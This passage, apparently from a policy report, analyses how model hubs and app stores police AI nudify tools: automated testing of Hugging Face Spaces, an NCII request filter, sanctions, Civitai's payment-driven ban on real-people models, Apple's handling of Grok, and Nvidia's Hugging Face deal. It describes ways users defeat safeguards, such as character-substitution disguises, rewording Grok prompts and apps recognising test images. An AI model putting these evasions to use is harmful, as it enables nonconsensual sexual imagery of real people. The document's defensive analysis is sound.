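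According to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026), France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, also referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French service for reporting illegal online content.

The technical objection has some merit because a Space can be almost any program. One might accept typed instructions, another a sketch, and a third might send the user's photograph to an outside company in a form Hugging Face can't easily read. There is no single point where every prompt appears as plain text, so one filter can't cover them all.

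A hub can test a Space as a visitor would, by submitting a picture and seeing what comes back, without having to inspect every request. AI Forensics built a prototype that does this and ran it on Hugging Face in August.

### How the automated test works

Bouchaud and Faddoul report that 83 per cent of the 55 image-editing Spaces that were trending on Hugging Face run on Gradio, a framework for building AI demonstrations. Gradio normally gives each app an interface for other programs, so a testing program can send a picture and a request and collect the result. About 46 of the 55 Spaces should be testable this way. Hugging Face would need another method for the remaining nine, such as reading their code or requiring a standard interface as a condition of hosting.

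Detecting nudity in the result isn't enough. A Space might replace the person in the photograph with an invented one, and a sexual picture of nobody in particular is not NCII. The test therefore looks for two things:

1. **Sexual content.** One program looks for exposed body parts, or a more general image classifier judges the picture as a whole.
2. **The same face.** A face-recognition program turns the faces in the original and the result into lists of numbers. Photographs of the same person produce similar lists, so the program measures how close the two lists are.

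If the result is sexual and the faces are similar enough, the test flags the Space. Free software already exists for both steps.

The threshold for "similar enough" is arbitrary, as Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge. The program will mistake an invented woman for the one in the photograph if the threshold is too low, and miss Spaces that slightly distort the face if it is too high. Ordinary nudity detectors also miss some abuse, because several users in the experiment wanted to sexualize a woman without removing her clothes. The test can't recognize a fake of a celebrity when the user supplies only a name, though a celebrity-recognition program could help. Only about 4 per cent of the NCII requests in the experiment involved public figures.

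Bouchaud and Faddoul report that the prototype found multiple Spaces capable of undressing people, but they give no total or error rates. The prototype shows that a small group of outsiders can automate the search. How well the search would work across the whole site is still unknown.

The developer of a Space could also learn to recognize the test picture and refuse only that one, so a hub would need to vary its pictures and wording. Hugging Face stores each Space's code, so it could repeat the test whenever the code changed. Apple can't see when an app's developer replaces a model on a remote server, and Hugging Face would have the same problem with any Space that relies on an outside service.

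The prototype makes Hugging Face's statement about filtering every prompt and output a weaker reason for leaving the most popular image editors untested. It doesn't refute the statement itself, because testing a Space occasionally is a different and much easier job.

Hugging Face must also decide what to do with a Space that tests positive, because a ban based on capability alone would cover seven of the nine leading models. The company could instead let the Space keep its model if it adds a filter and then passes the same test.

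### A filter that developers can add

A free filter for this purpose later appeared on Hugging Face under an account called hfmlsoc. The name suggests the company's machine learning and society team, but the filter's documentation doesn't identify the account's owner. *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes the filter as a small language model that reads an editing request and estimates the risk that fulfilling it would produce NCII. The model is small enough to run without noticeably slowing a demonstration. Its developers wanted to block a good deal of abuse with little computation, and they accepted that determined users would get past it.

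The developers needed examples of abusive requests to train the filter, but the large open-weight models they tried refused to write any, so they used a version of Grok.

The second version, hfmlsoc's *ncii-guard-v02*, gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the developer of a Space sets the threshold for flagging a request. Its developers tested it on 980 requests, of which 70 sought NCII. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 60 of the 70 and wrongly flagged nine harmless requests. At 0.935, it caught 58 and wrongly flagged three.

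These results are for requests in ordinary English. The developers also tested 35 ways of disguising the requests, such as replacing letters with digits or similar-looking letters from other alphabets. At a threshold of 0.5, the typical share caught fell from 86 to 73 per cent, and to about half against the most effective disguises. The test included only 70 abusive requests, so small differences between disguises mean little.

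Language is a more serious limitation. The developers warn against using the second version on languages other than English, but AI Forensics received requests in 33 languages. The filter also reads only the text, so it can't determine whether the photograph shows an adult or a child, or whether the person in it consented. The developers therefore recommend it as one signal for a human reviewer and advise against using it to block requests automatically.

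The second version had 31,271 downloads in a month, compared with 28 for the first. Download counts don't measure how many Spaces use it, because one app may download the model many times. There is no public sign that Hugging Face has applied it to all image-editing Spaces. As long as it remains optional, it will mainly help developers who didn't intend their Spaces for abuse, since anyone who builds a Space to undress people has no reason to install it.

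Hugging Face has owned Gradio since 2021, so it could make such a filter harder to avoid by building it into the framework and switching it on by default for image editing. Developers could still remove it, but a search of the source code would find the Spaces where they had.

### Where to search first

As with malware, most flags will be false alarms if violations are rare enough. Let *p* be the share of models that break a rule, *s* the share of those that a test catches, and *f* the share of permitted models that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then:

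ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a hub hosts 3,000,000 models, of which 0.5 per cent break the rule. Its test catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other models. Now suppose the hub uses the same test on only its 20,000 image editors, 10 per cent of which break the rule.

| | Whole hub | Image editors only |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 3,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Models that break the rule | 15,000 | 2,000 |
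| Correct flags | 14,250 | 1,900 |
| False flags | 59,700 | 360 |
| Share of flags that are right | 19% | 84% |
| Violations missed | 750 | 100 |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking the flags from a search of the whole hub would take about 12,300 hours, or nearly seven years for one reviewer. Checking those from the image editors would take about 380 hours, or ten weeks. A hub that removed every flagged model without a human check would wrongly delete 59,700 models if it searched everything and 360 if it searched only the image editors.

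Searching only image editors would miss 13,000 of the imaginary hub's 15,000 violations. The hub would have to search other categories afterwards, and its flags would become less accurate as it reached categories where violations are rarer. Across the remaining 2,980,000 models, only about 17 per cent of the flags would be right.

Running a second test with the same error rates on the flagged models would reduce the 59,700 false flags to about 1,200 and keep about 13,500 of the correct ones, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Real tests are seldom that independent. For instance, a model that specializes in medical illustrations might set off two different nudity detectors for the same harmless reason.

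Hugging Face should begin with Spaces that edit photographs, starting with the most popular. AI Forensics' results suggest that violations are common there. Visitors need no technical skill to use a Space, and the company can switch one off or require a filter. It should then check downloadable image models whose names, tags or neighbouring files suggest pornography or a real person's likeness. Testing millions of obscure models with no such signs would use most of the reviewers' time and find relatively little, so the hub could rely on reports and occasional random samples for these. The samples would show whether violations had moved into a category that nobody was searching.

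The same arithmetic applies to filtering requests. At a threshold of 0.5, hfmlsoc's filter wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of harmless requests. In AI Forensics' experiment, roughly 61 per cent of submissions were attempts to undress or sexualize someone. If the filter's error rates held there, more than 99 per cent of its warnings would be correct. At the same error rates, only about 8 per cent would be correct on a service where one request in a thousand was abusive.

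## Choosing a sanction and tracking what happens after it

Once a moderator has confirmed that a model or app breaks a rule, the platform must choose a sanction. Platforms control search, downloads, hosting and accounts separately, so they can withdraw one of these services and keep providing the rest. A mild sanction does less damage if the moderator was wrong, but it leaves more of the harm in place.

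### From a warning to a ban

The table runs from the mildest sanction to the most severe.

| Sanction | What it stops | What remains possible | What a developer loses if the platform is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Use by people who didn't know what the item was | Every deliberate use | Some visitors and some reputation |
| Required changes | One fault, such as a missing filter | Use of older copies, and reversal of the change by anyone who has the files | Working time, and perhaps a legitimate feature |
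| Loss of search ranking | Discovery by people who are browsing | Access through a direct link | Most new users, often without knowing why |
| Gating | Anonymous and automatic downloads | Downloads by anyone who accepts the terms or gives false details | Users who won't identify themselves |
| Switching off the hosted demo | Use by people who can't run the model themselves | Downloads and private use | The easiest way to show the work, and any income from it |
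| Regional blocking | Ordinary access from one country | Access from elsewhere, or through a VPN, which hides the user's location | All ordinary users in that country |
| Removal | New downloads from that platform | Use of existing copies, and uploads to other sites | The page, its incoming links and its download history |
| Account ban | Everything the person publishes under that name | A new account, or a different platform | Every project, including those that broke no rule |

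A label works only if someone applies it. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for image models whose pages advertised something that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. They found 23,947, counting copies on different hubs separately. Three-quarters offered sexual content, some of which certain hubs allow, and only 935 offered the likeness of a real person. Many of the files were stored on Hugging Face and linked from an outside archive. Only about 12 per cent of the repositories holding them carried Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" label.

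Required changes to a model are hard to maintain once people have its files. Of the 1,141 complete models that Wang and colleagues found, only 45 came with Stable Diffusion's optional filter for explicit images, and eight had pages explaining how to switch it off. A platform has more control over models it runs itself. In July 2025 Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Civitai would remove Stability AI's core models from its own image generator on 30 July.

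Account bans achieve the most where a few people upload many models. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded Civitai's celebrity models, and that one of them had uploaded 975. Half of the users had uploaded only one such model each, so banning them would have achieved little more than deleting those models.

The right sanction also depends on whether changes could make the item acceptable. A photo-editing Space can return once it has a filter, but a hub should immediately remove a model whose whole purpose is to make pornography of a particular person without their consent, because no change would make it acceptable.

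### Notice, reasons and appeals

A developer needs a notice that identifies the item, quotes the rule and describes the evidence, such as the picture a Space produced in a test. The notice should also explain how to fix the problem. The developer of the virtual fitting app that Apple rejected knew which guideline the app had broken but still had to ask on a forum how to comply.

Appeals should go to someone who didn't make the original decision, and the platform should set itself a deadline for deciding them, because an app restored after three months may already have lost its users to a competitor. Where waiting would be dangerous, the platform can act first and hear the appeal afterwards, provided it can undo the sanction. PyPI does this when it quarantines a package. A model hub could likewise block downloads but keep the file, the page and the download history until the appeal is over.

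A hub could replace each deleted page with a short public record of the date, the rule broken, the sanction and the result of any appeal. Other uploaders could then learn what the hub allows, and researchers could check whether it treats similar models alike. They can do neither in the case of a hacking model that Hugging Face removed without explanation in October 2026. The record needn't name the developer, who may have made an honest mistake, and it shouldn't name anyone whose face the model copied.

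That person also needs a way to appeal, because leaving the model up may harm them far more than removing it would harm its developer.

### Civitai before the ban

Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people is probably the best-documented case of a hub removing AI models in bulk. Shortly before the ban, Hawkins and colleagues collected every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. They found another 197 deepfake models in a narrower search of Hugging Face.

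Four-fifths of the Civitai models were LoRAs, the small add-on files. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted individual women. Most were actors or musicians, but elsewhere in the collection the researchers found a model of an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. The supply was growing quickly, with almost 2,400 new models in December 2024 alone.

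The download figures don't show what people made. Some users may have only wanted a portrait of a film star, while others may have used a single download to make hundreds of sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues looked for clues in the tags and found "sexy" on 14.5 per cent of the models but "nude" on only 0.2 per cent. Uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people but allowed models of them if the sample pictures were not sexual.

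Users exploited this gap by combining models of people with pornographic ones at home. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes online groups that regularly linked to Civitai for this purpose. The site also encouraged people to make more models of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) mentions a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. Of the 221,304 Civitai items in its survey, 33,804 carried a flag for a real person's likeness, which is close to the count Hawkins and colleagues reached from the tags.

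### The payment companies' demands

These rules changed largely because of pressure from payment companies. In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of content, including incest, some fetishes, self-harm and guns pointed at people. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site also stopped creators from earning money on content featuring real people and made that content harder to find.

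These changes did not satisfy Civitai's card processor. On 20 May, Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users that the processor would stop serving the site that Friday. The processor stopped a day early, without warning. Users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for Buzz, the site's currency, and Civitai expected its creators to earn less.

Civitai attributed the decision to payment companies that consider AI sites high-risk, especially if users may post sexual material, even when the material is legal and moderated. Some users asked why Civitai didn't now reverse the April rules. It replied that specialist processors would not begin talks unless those rules were in place.

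On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) went much further, banning all models and images of real people, famous or private, even if the content was innocent. The ban included fan art of Indiana Jones if it showed the character as Harrison Ford. Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to complete it that week.

Civitai also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which the US president had signed three days earlier. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Act prohibits knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent and requires online services to set up a removal procedure. A ban on innocent portraits, and on the models that make them, goes well beyond this. The payment companies' conditions better explain how broad and sudden the ban was.

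The broad ban also removed models that few people would object to. 404 Media found two deleted models of Vladimir Putin, which someone might use for satire. Anyone who had shared a model of their own face lost it too. Civitai said it was working with other companies on a way to verify consent, which might allow some models to return.

The ban helped Civitai commercially. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) reports that card payments resumed in October through the processor Stripe, on a service called Civitai Green. By then the company was using software to detect celebrities, and its users were submitting millions of image ratings a month. Such software is much less help with private individuals because, as Maiberg pointed out in May, an automated system would not recognize somebody who isn't well known.

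### Where the models went

Users had started an archiving project in early May, when Civitai first disclosed the pressure from its payment processor. After the ban, Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time to retrieve their models, but many models became unavailable to everyone else sooner than the archivists had expected. One archivist said "many thousands" could no longer be backed up. Civitai's approach suggests how a hub can give developers notice without giving everyone else time to copy their files.

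The archivists still saved more than 5,000 of the banned models, which 404 Media found on Hugging Face in July. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000. That total is consistent with the earlier count of 34,439, since uploads at December's rate would have added about 12,000 by the end of May.

The archivists gave the copies names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. To find a copy, users had to know about a separate archive site and enter the model's old name, old address or digital fingerprint there. The site then showed what the model could do and linked to the copy on Hugging Face.

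If a hub's public record of removals included the fingerprints of banned files, people could use this search tool to find surviving copies. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share fingerprints with each other, which the hubs could do privately.

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions. It removed some of the models that Transformer reported later that month but did not ban the most prolific uploaders, and Transformer soon found many more deepfake models in the same accounts. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) criticizes the company for leaving some models up for almost five months despite repeated requests. Transformer gives the same figure for one model but counts from its upload. Hugging Face was slow to find that model, but the upload must have come before Civitai's ban, so the ban can't have caused it.

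Wang and colleagues traced one archive's links to 3,820 model files on Hugging Face. Four-fifths of the repositories had a blank description or none at all, but only 424 accounts had uploaded the files. Reviewing that many accounts is manageable, so Hugging Face could still remove much of the archive without searching its entire site.

404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a rival to Civitai, also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July. Like Civitai, it cited pressure from payment processors. A payment company can therefore limit displacement between hubs, which a single hub cannot do, but only among sites that need its services.

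About half of all the April models in Wang and colleagues' data appeared on the archive on 24 April, the day after Civitai's first round of changes. They describe this as a mass migration, but everything on the archive is copied from another site, so it looks more like a bulk import than thousands of developers leaving. New uploads of such models to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Most of May came before the ban on real people, so these numbers don't measure the ban's effect.

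Some models can also be used without a download. Wang and colleagues found that 3,930 of the models they had identified were in the catalogues of two companies that run image models for other developers. Neither company discloses how often customers use these models.

### Paid requests that stayed online

Civitai also lets users post "bounties", which offer payment for custom models and images. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. It identifies 323 requests for depictions of real people, 289 of which targeted women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but most were for LoRAs, which a buyer could later combine with a pornographic model.

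Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, nine months before it banned models of them, but many of the requests remained on the site. Civitai attached a notice to some of them, which limited the results to non-commercial, "worksafe" images and told the person depicted how to ask for removal. Based on percentages reported by Ghosh and colleagues, the notice was missing from about 43 of the 299 non-sexual requests and 10 of the 24 sexual ones. The other 270 had the notice, so Civitai seems to have known that most of the requests involved real people and left them up.

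Both kinds of request were still online when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper. In February 2026, Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* cited *MIT Technology Review* for the same finding and added that users' responses were also available. Neither account distinguishes new requests from old ones that Civitai had failed to remove. They are good evidence of poor enforcement, but they don't show how many people were still making requests after May 2025.

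### Measuring what remains

The number of removals shows how much moderators have done, but it can rise simply because people are uploading more prohibited models. To judge a ban, a researcher needs to know how many of the banned models are still available from any source and how much people use them.

Let *r* be the share of banned models that reappear elsewhere, and let *t* be the downloads each copy receives, as a share of what the original used to receive. If the models were equally popular, the share of the original use that remains is:

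remaining use = r × t

Suppose 15 per cent of the models reappear and each draws 20 per cent of its former downloads. Then 3 per cent of the use remains (0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03). If half reappear and draw as many downloads as before, 50 per cent remains.

Some models are more popular than others, and archivists will probably save the most popular ones first. If the 15 per cent that reappear used to account for 60 per cent of downloads, the result is 0.60 × 0.20, or 12 per cent. The last column applies each result to Civitai's celebrity models, which averaged about 573,000 downloads a month in the period Hawkins and colleagues studied.

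| Invented outcome | Share of former downloads that the surviving models represent | Traffic compared with before | Use that remains | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% reappear, chosen at random | 15% | 20% | 3% | 17,000 |
| 15% reappear, mostly favourites | 60% | 20% | 12% | 69,000 |
| Half reappear, chosen at random | 50% | 100% | 50% | 287,000 |

The first quantity, *r*, is known only roughly. 404 Media's figures suggest that about a tenth of Civitai's banned models had reached Hugging Face by July 2025, but both of its totals are minimums and volunteers were still uploading. Wang and colleagues later found that Civitai had removed 997 of the archive's models in their study, or 12 per cent. This is not a reappearance rate, because it is a share of the archive's models rather than of the models Civitai had banned.

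Nobody has measured *t*, the traffic to the copies. Hugging Face counts downloads per repository, and a third of the repositories behind the archive held more than 100 model files each. The archive's pages show an average of about 23,000 downloads per model, compared with 1,549 for such models on Civitai. But the archive collects its information from other sites, so its totals may include downloads from before a ban. Nobody has measured how often people use copies they had already saved, or how many have switched to another kind of tool.

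A hub could make these questions much easier to answer by saving the fingerprint and download count of every model before it announces a ban. Researchers could then search other sites for the same files each month and ask those sites for their download figures. They would also need to track some similar models that the hub still permits, because interest in that type of model may fall for reasons unrelated to the ban.

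### Surviving copies and casual users

People who know where to look can still find banned models. For 41 days in early 2026, Cui, Wu and Zhang followed a 4chan board where users request and exchange fake sexual images of real people (*From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026). The researchers collected working links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, and 98.7 per cent of these led to a single archive. Of the models shared through that archive, 63 per cent had disappeared from their original site at least once. Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should concentrate on keeping such models from being published, because deleting them later is difficult.

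But Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked, so their figures exclude any model that had disappeared permanently. The people on that 4chan board are also unusually determined. A casual user who searches Civitai or Hugging Face for an actress's name, finds nothing and gives up would not appear in the study.

Some evidence suggests that the ban inconvenienced even committed users. Maiberg reported that a prolific creator in a Telegram group for fake pornography complained that the removals "really affect me". Maiberg reasonably expected the setback to be temporary, since the people who had made the models could upload them elsewhere. But by July only about a tenth of them had turned up on Hugging Face, and Tensor.Art had imposed its own restrictions.

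The ban also reduced the incentive to make new celebrity models. Thousands of people had been uploading them to a site with a large audience, tips and a leaderboard. An archive can preserve their old work but offers much less reason to produce more. Old LoRAs also become less useful as people move to newer base models.

A ban won't stop determined users, but it can still reduce harm if most people are not that determined, so the claim that bans are futile is too strong. This reasoning works for fake nudes because each additional user adds harm. It would be less reassuring for an advanced open-weight model if one person with one copy could cause a disaster.

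Even with fake nudes, fewer downloads may not mean proportionately fewer images. Many people on the 4chan board don't run models themselves. They post a photograph and wait for someone with the skills and equipment to make the fake. The most prolific producer made 780 of the images and videos in the study. A ban that deters a thousand casual downloaders but not that producer may prevent fewer images than the download figures suggest.

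Newer tools are also making models of particular people less necessary, because they can undress or animate someone from a single photograph. Cui and colleagues estimate that 56 per cent of the fake images and videos they found depicted people who were not celebrities, based on software that was right 88 per cent of the time in a test. Hardly anyone shares a model of an unknown person, so Civitai's ban does little for these victims. They depend more on whether hubs put filters on image-editing Spaces and whether app stores remove nudify apps.

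## Enforcing rules against powerful developers and the platform's own interests

Apple loses almost nothing when it removes a nudify app by an unknown developer. In January 2026 it found similar violations in two apps owned by Elon Musk's companies: Grok, xAI's chatbot, and X, the social network where users could call on Grok in their posts. Removing them would have annoyed many iPhone owners and started a public fight with Musk. Scholars of regulation call it capture when enforcement favours a powerful customer in this way, or the business interests of the enforcer's owner.

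### The private threat to remove Grok

Around the turn of the year, X users were asking Grok to sexualize photographs of real people and posting the results. In *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, Senator Ron Wyden's office described sexualized pictures of children and altered pictures of women being abused or killed. Researchers had reportedly found that the Grok app had made more than 70 sexualized images of children since August.

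On 9 January Wyden and fellow senators Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked the heads of Apple and Google to remove both apps until Musk dealt with the problem. They argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that their stores are safer than direct downloads. They also pointed out that both companies, after government pressure, had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement.

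Apple made no public comment. It answered the senators in a letter on 30 January, which became public only in April, when NBC News obtained it. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple had found both X and Grok in violation of its guidelines and demanded a plan for moderating content. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the "changes didn't go far enough". Apple then reviewed new versions of both apps and decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not. It warned that it might remove Grok unless xAI made more changes, and later approved another version of Grok.

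Apple's letter mentions that approval, so the exchange must have ended by 30 January. Both apps stayed in the store throughout. When Apple rejects an update, people can still download the previous version, and Grok generates its images on xAI's servers, so the rejections alone did nothing to stop the images. They mattered because Apple might remove the app next.

In January xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted edits of real people and blocked image generation in some countries. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that month, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* calls Apple the instigator of xAI's changes, which is more than the evidence supports. Blocking a feature country by country looks more like a response to national governments than to Apple, whose content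 rules apply worldwide.

With the changes, far fewer of Grok's sexualized deepfakes were appearing on X by April, but NBC found that Grok could still make them and that some users had changed their prompts. That month's Tech Transparency Project audit also included a small iPhone app that got its explicit images from Grok, so xAI's fixes to its own apps evidently hadn't stopped people from getting such images through other apps. X responded to NBC's report by listing its safeguards, including prompt filters and continuous monitoring.

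Google had clearer grounds to act than Apple, because its AI policy specifically prohibits apps that generate nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. But no comparable letter from Google has come out, and it isn't publicly known whether Google warned xAI, demanded changes or did nothing.

### Leniency or leverage

Apple may have given xAI several chances because it didn't want to remove such prominent apps. It may also have judged, correctly, that a threat would protect more people than a removal. Removing Grok from the App Store would have stopped new iPhone downloads, but existing copies would have kept working and anyone could still have used Grok on the web. If xAI restricted the model on its servers, the change could protect people from misuse on any device.

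That is a good argument for putting pressure on xAI, but it doesn't show that Apple had to leave the apps up in the meantime. Apple could have removed Grok and promised to restore it after a satisfactory fix. This would have put at least as much pressure on xAI, and iPhone owners could not have downloaded the app until it was fixed. Apple had a stronger reason to leave X up, because most of its users had nothing to do with the images and would have lost updates to an app they used for news and conversation.

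Apple treated many small developers more harshly. After the January audit of nudify apps, it removed some of their apps outright. However, some of the small apps did little besides undress people, so fixing them would have left little of the product. Apple gave others, such as DreamFace, a chance to change. It has not explained how it chose between removing an app and warning its developer.

The best comparison would be a small general-purpose image app with the same fault as Grok. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish the two explanations.

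| Evidence | Expected if Apple was lenient | Expected if the threat was the better tool | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for xAI | None, or one that kept moving | Short and firm | No |
| Small general-purpose apps with the same fault | Removal without a warning | The same chances to fix it | Partly: Apple removed some nudify apps and warned other developers |
| Testing before approval | Apple relied on xAI's description | Apple's staff tried to misuse the new version | No |
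| Abuse after approval | Continues, and Apple does nothing more | Falls, and Apple renews the threat if it returns | Partly: fewer deepfakes on X, but Grok could still make them |

The evidence so far is mixed. Apple rejected two inadequate submissions, which a company determined to ignore the problem would not have done. But it approved a version whose safeguards people could still get around three months later. Threatening removal is a good substitute for removing an app only if the store is prepared to repeat the threat, and there is no public sign that Apple did so after NBC's tests.

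Apple's June 2026 rule on user-generated content sets out much the same process that Apple used privately with xAI. If Apple now gives unknown developers the same opportunity, accusations of favouritism in later cases will be weaker.

### Commission on the apps a store polices

Apple and Google earn money from apps that they may have to remove. Apple takes a standard commission of 30 per cent on digital purchases, and 15 per cent from most small developers and on subscriptions after their first year. The two stores together received at most about $35 million of the revenue from the apps in the January nudify audit. Apple's services division, which includes the App Store, takes in more than $100 billion a year, so Apple is unlikely to risk a scandal to protect its share of those apps' revenue.

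Commission probably matters more when a store decides how hard to look for violations. The store pays for every reviewer and test, and loses a little income whenever this work uncovers a violation in an app that sells well. So it can spend too little on searching without anyone deciding to protect a particular app.

A store loses more commission when it removes a big developer's app. Suppose an AI app sells $200 million of subscriptions a year through a store that takes 30 per cent. Removing it for a month would cost the store $5 million. Removing an app that sells $20,000 a year, at 15 per cent, would cost $250 over the same period. Even if the store applied the same written rule to both, it would have a reason to look for an alternative to removing the larger app.

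Some fixes also earn money for the developer and the app store. When xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, it made users easier to trace and reduced casual abuse. It also gave people a reason to subscribe, and Apple earns a commission on subscriptions bought inside the app.

The same interest can make a store very strict. In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to the game Fortnite, avoiding Apple's commission, and Apple removed the game within hours. Critics of Apple's patience with Grok often make a comparison that is not entirely fair, because Epic had broken a clear rule on purpose and was ready to sue, whereas Apple had to judge whether xAI's changes were adequate. Still, Apple showed that it can remove a very popular app the same day when it wants to.

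### Competing with the apps under review

Apple and Google also make their own apps, so enforcing a safety rule may remove a competitor. Apple added a tool called Screen Time to the iPhone in 2018. In April 2019, The New York Times reported that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded screen-time and parental-control apps. Apple said the apps relied on mobile device management, a technology that companies use to control employees' phones and that can give an app's maker access to very private information.

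The danger was real, and the removals also helped Apple's own product. Apple could benefit from a justified rule, so it is more useful to ask whether Apple had tolerated the same technology before it had a competing product, and whether a narrower rule would have worked. Some of the apps had been in the store for years. In June 2019 Apple began allowing parental-control apps to use the technology under strict conditions, which suggests that it could have regulated them without removing so many.

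A conflict of this kind can also make a store too cautious about enforcing its rules. In August 2025, xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that Apple favoured OpenAI's ChatGPT, which it had built into the iPhone, and held Grok back in the store's rankings. If Apple had removed Grok five months later, xAI could have presented the removal as more evidence for its case. There is no evidence that the lawsuit influenced Apple's decision, but it is another possible explanation for why Apple kept Grok in the store, besides lost commission and Musk's fame.

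### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Model hubs rarely take a commission on downloads, but a hub's owner may profit from what people do with the models. In September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, or about 86 times Hugging Face's annualized revenue, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hugging Face had rejected a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the investment would have made Nvidia the company's largest minority shareholder and that the founders wanted to keep the platform independent.

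In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026), the analyst Zeus Kerravala explains Nvidia's interest in open models. A company that sells access to its own model wants that model to win, whereas Nvidia gains when many people train, alter and run many models, because all of this takes computing power. Open models also protect Nvidia against large customers such as Meta and Microsoft, which are building their own chips.

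Hugging Face's revenue is tiny compared with Nvidia's. TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) gives Hugging Face's annualized revenue as about $150 million and Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue as $96.2 billion. At that rate, a 0.04 per cent increase in Nvidia's sales would bring in as much as Hugging Face's entire revenue. Nvidia therefore has good reason to run the hub in whatever way most increases the use of models, even if the hub loses money.

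This gives Nvidia little reason to protect models made for undressing people. These models use a very small part of the world's computing power, and a scandal could cost far more than they bring in. A rule that kept the most capable open-weight models off the hub, or made users get approval before downloading them, would create a more serious conflict, because companies run those models on large numbers of expensive chips. In July both companies also signed an open letter urging American policymakers to keep advanced model weights accessible. None of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model, according to James (2026) in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

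Nvidia might also be more lenient with its own models. It has released more than 500 on Hugging Face and is the largest contributor there. Morningstar's *Nvidia* says this could create a conflict of interest, but that developers are unlikely to leave. Moderators at an Nvidia-owned hub would sometimes have to decide whether an Nvidia model, or a variant of one, breaks the rules.

### What Nvidia has promised

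Nvidia's promises are mostly about openness. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) finds three in the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission: the platform will stay open, people will still upload and download the models they choose, and Hugging Face will support other makers' chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added on social media and Nvidia's blog that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips to build on the platform or deploy models through it, but that promise isn't in the filing.

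These promises address the fear that Nvidia will disadvantage rival chipmakers. They don't settle who will write the content policy, whether Nvidia can overrule a moderator, or how Hugging Face will handle complaints about Nvidia's models. Read literally, the promise that people can upload whatever they choose would prohibit takedowns. Nvidia presumably doesn't mean that, but an uploader could cite the promise to contest a model's removal.

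Huang mentions safety only as one of several things that Nvidia's engineering and infrastructure could improve. Nvidia's help could still be valuable, because scanning files and testing models cost money, and Kerravala considers Hugging Face underfunded for its importance. After the sale, Hugging Face would find it much harder to argue that it can't afford to test its most popular image editors.

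Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, offers another safeguard: "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it." Forking means copying the code and developing the copy separately. Kerravala considers this a stronger check than any promise, because Nvidia would waste its money if developers left. The threat of leaving is a reasonable check on unfair treatment of rival chips, because the developers it harms can leave. It does much less to prevent lax moderation, because the people a model harms are rarely users who could leave. Copying the code also doesn't provide the storage and bandwidth needed to host three million models.

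The sale has not gone through. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, says the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. Huang, who had made the promise about Nvidia's chips, left the company in November and returned as chief executive on 1 December. He held no post there for those few weeks, which is a good reason to put such promises in a binding document.

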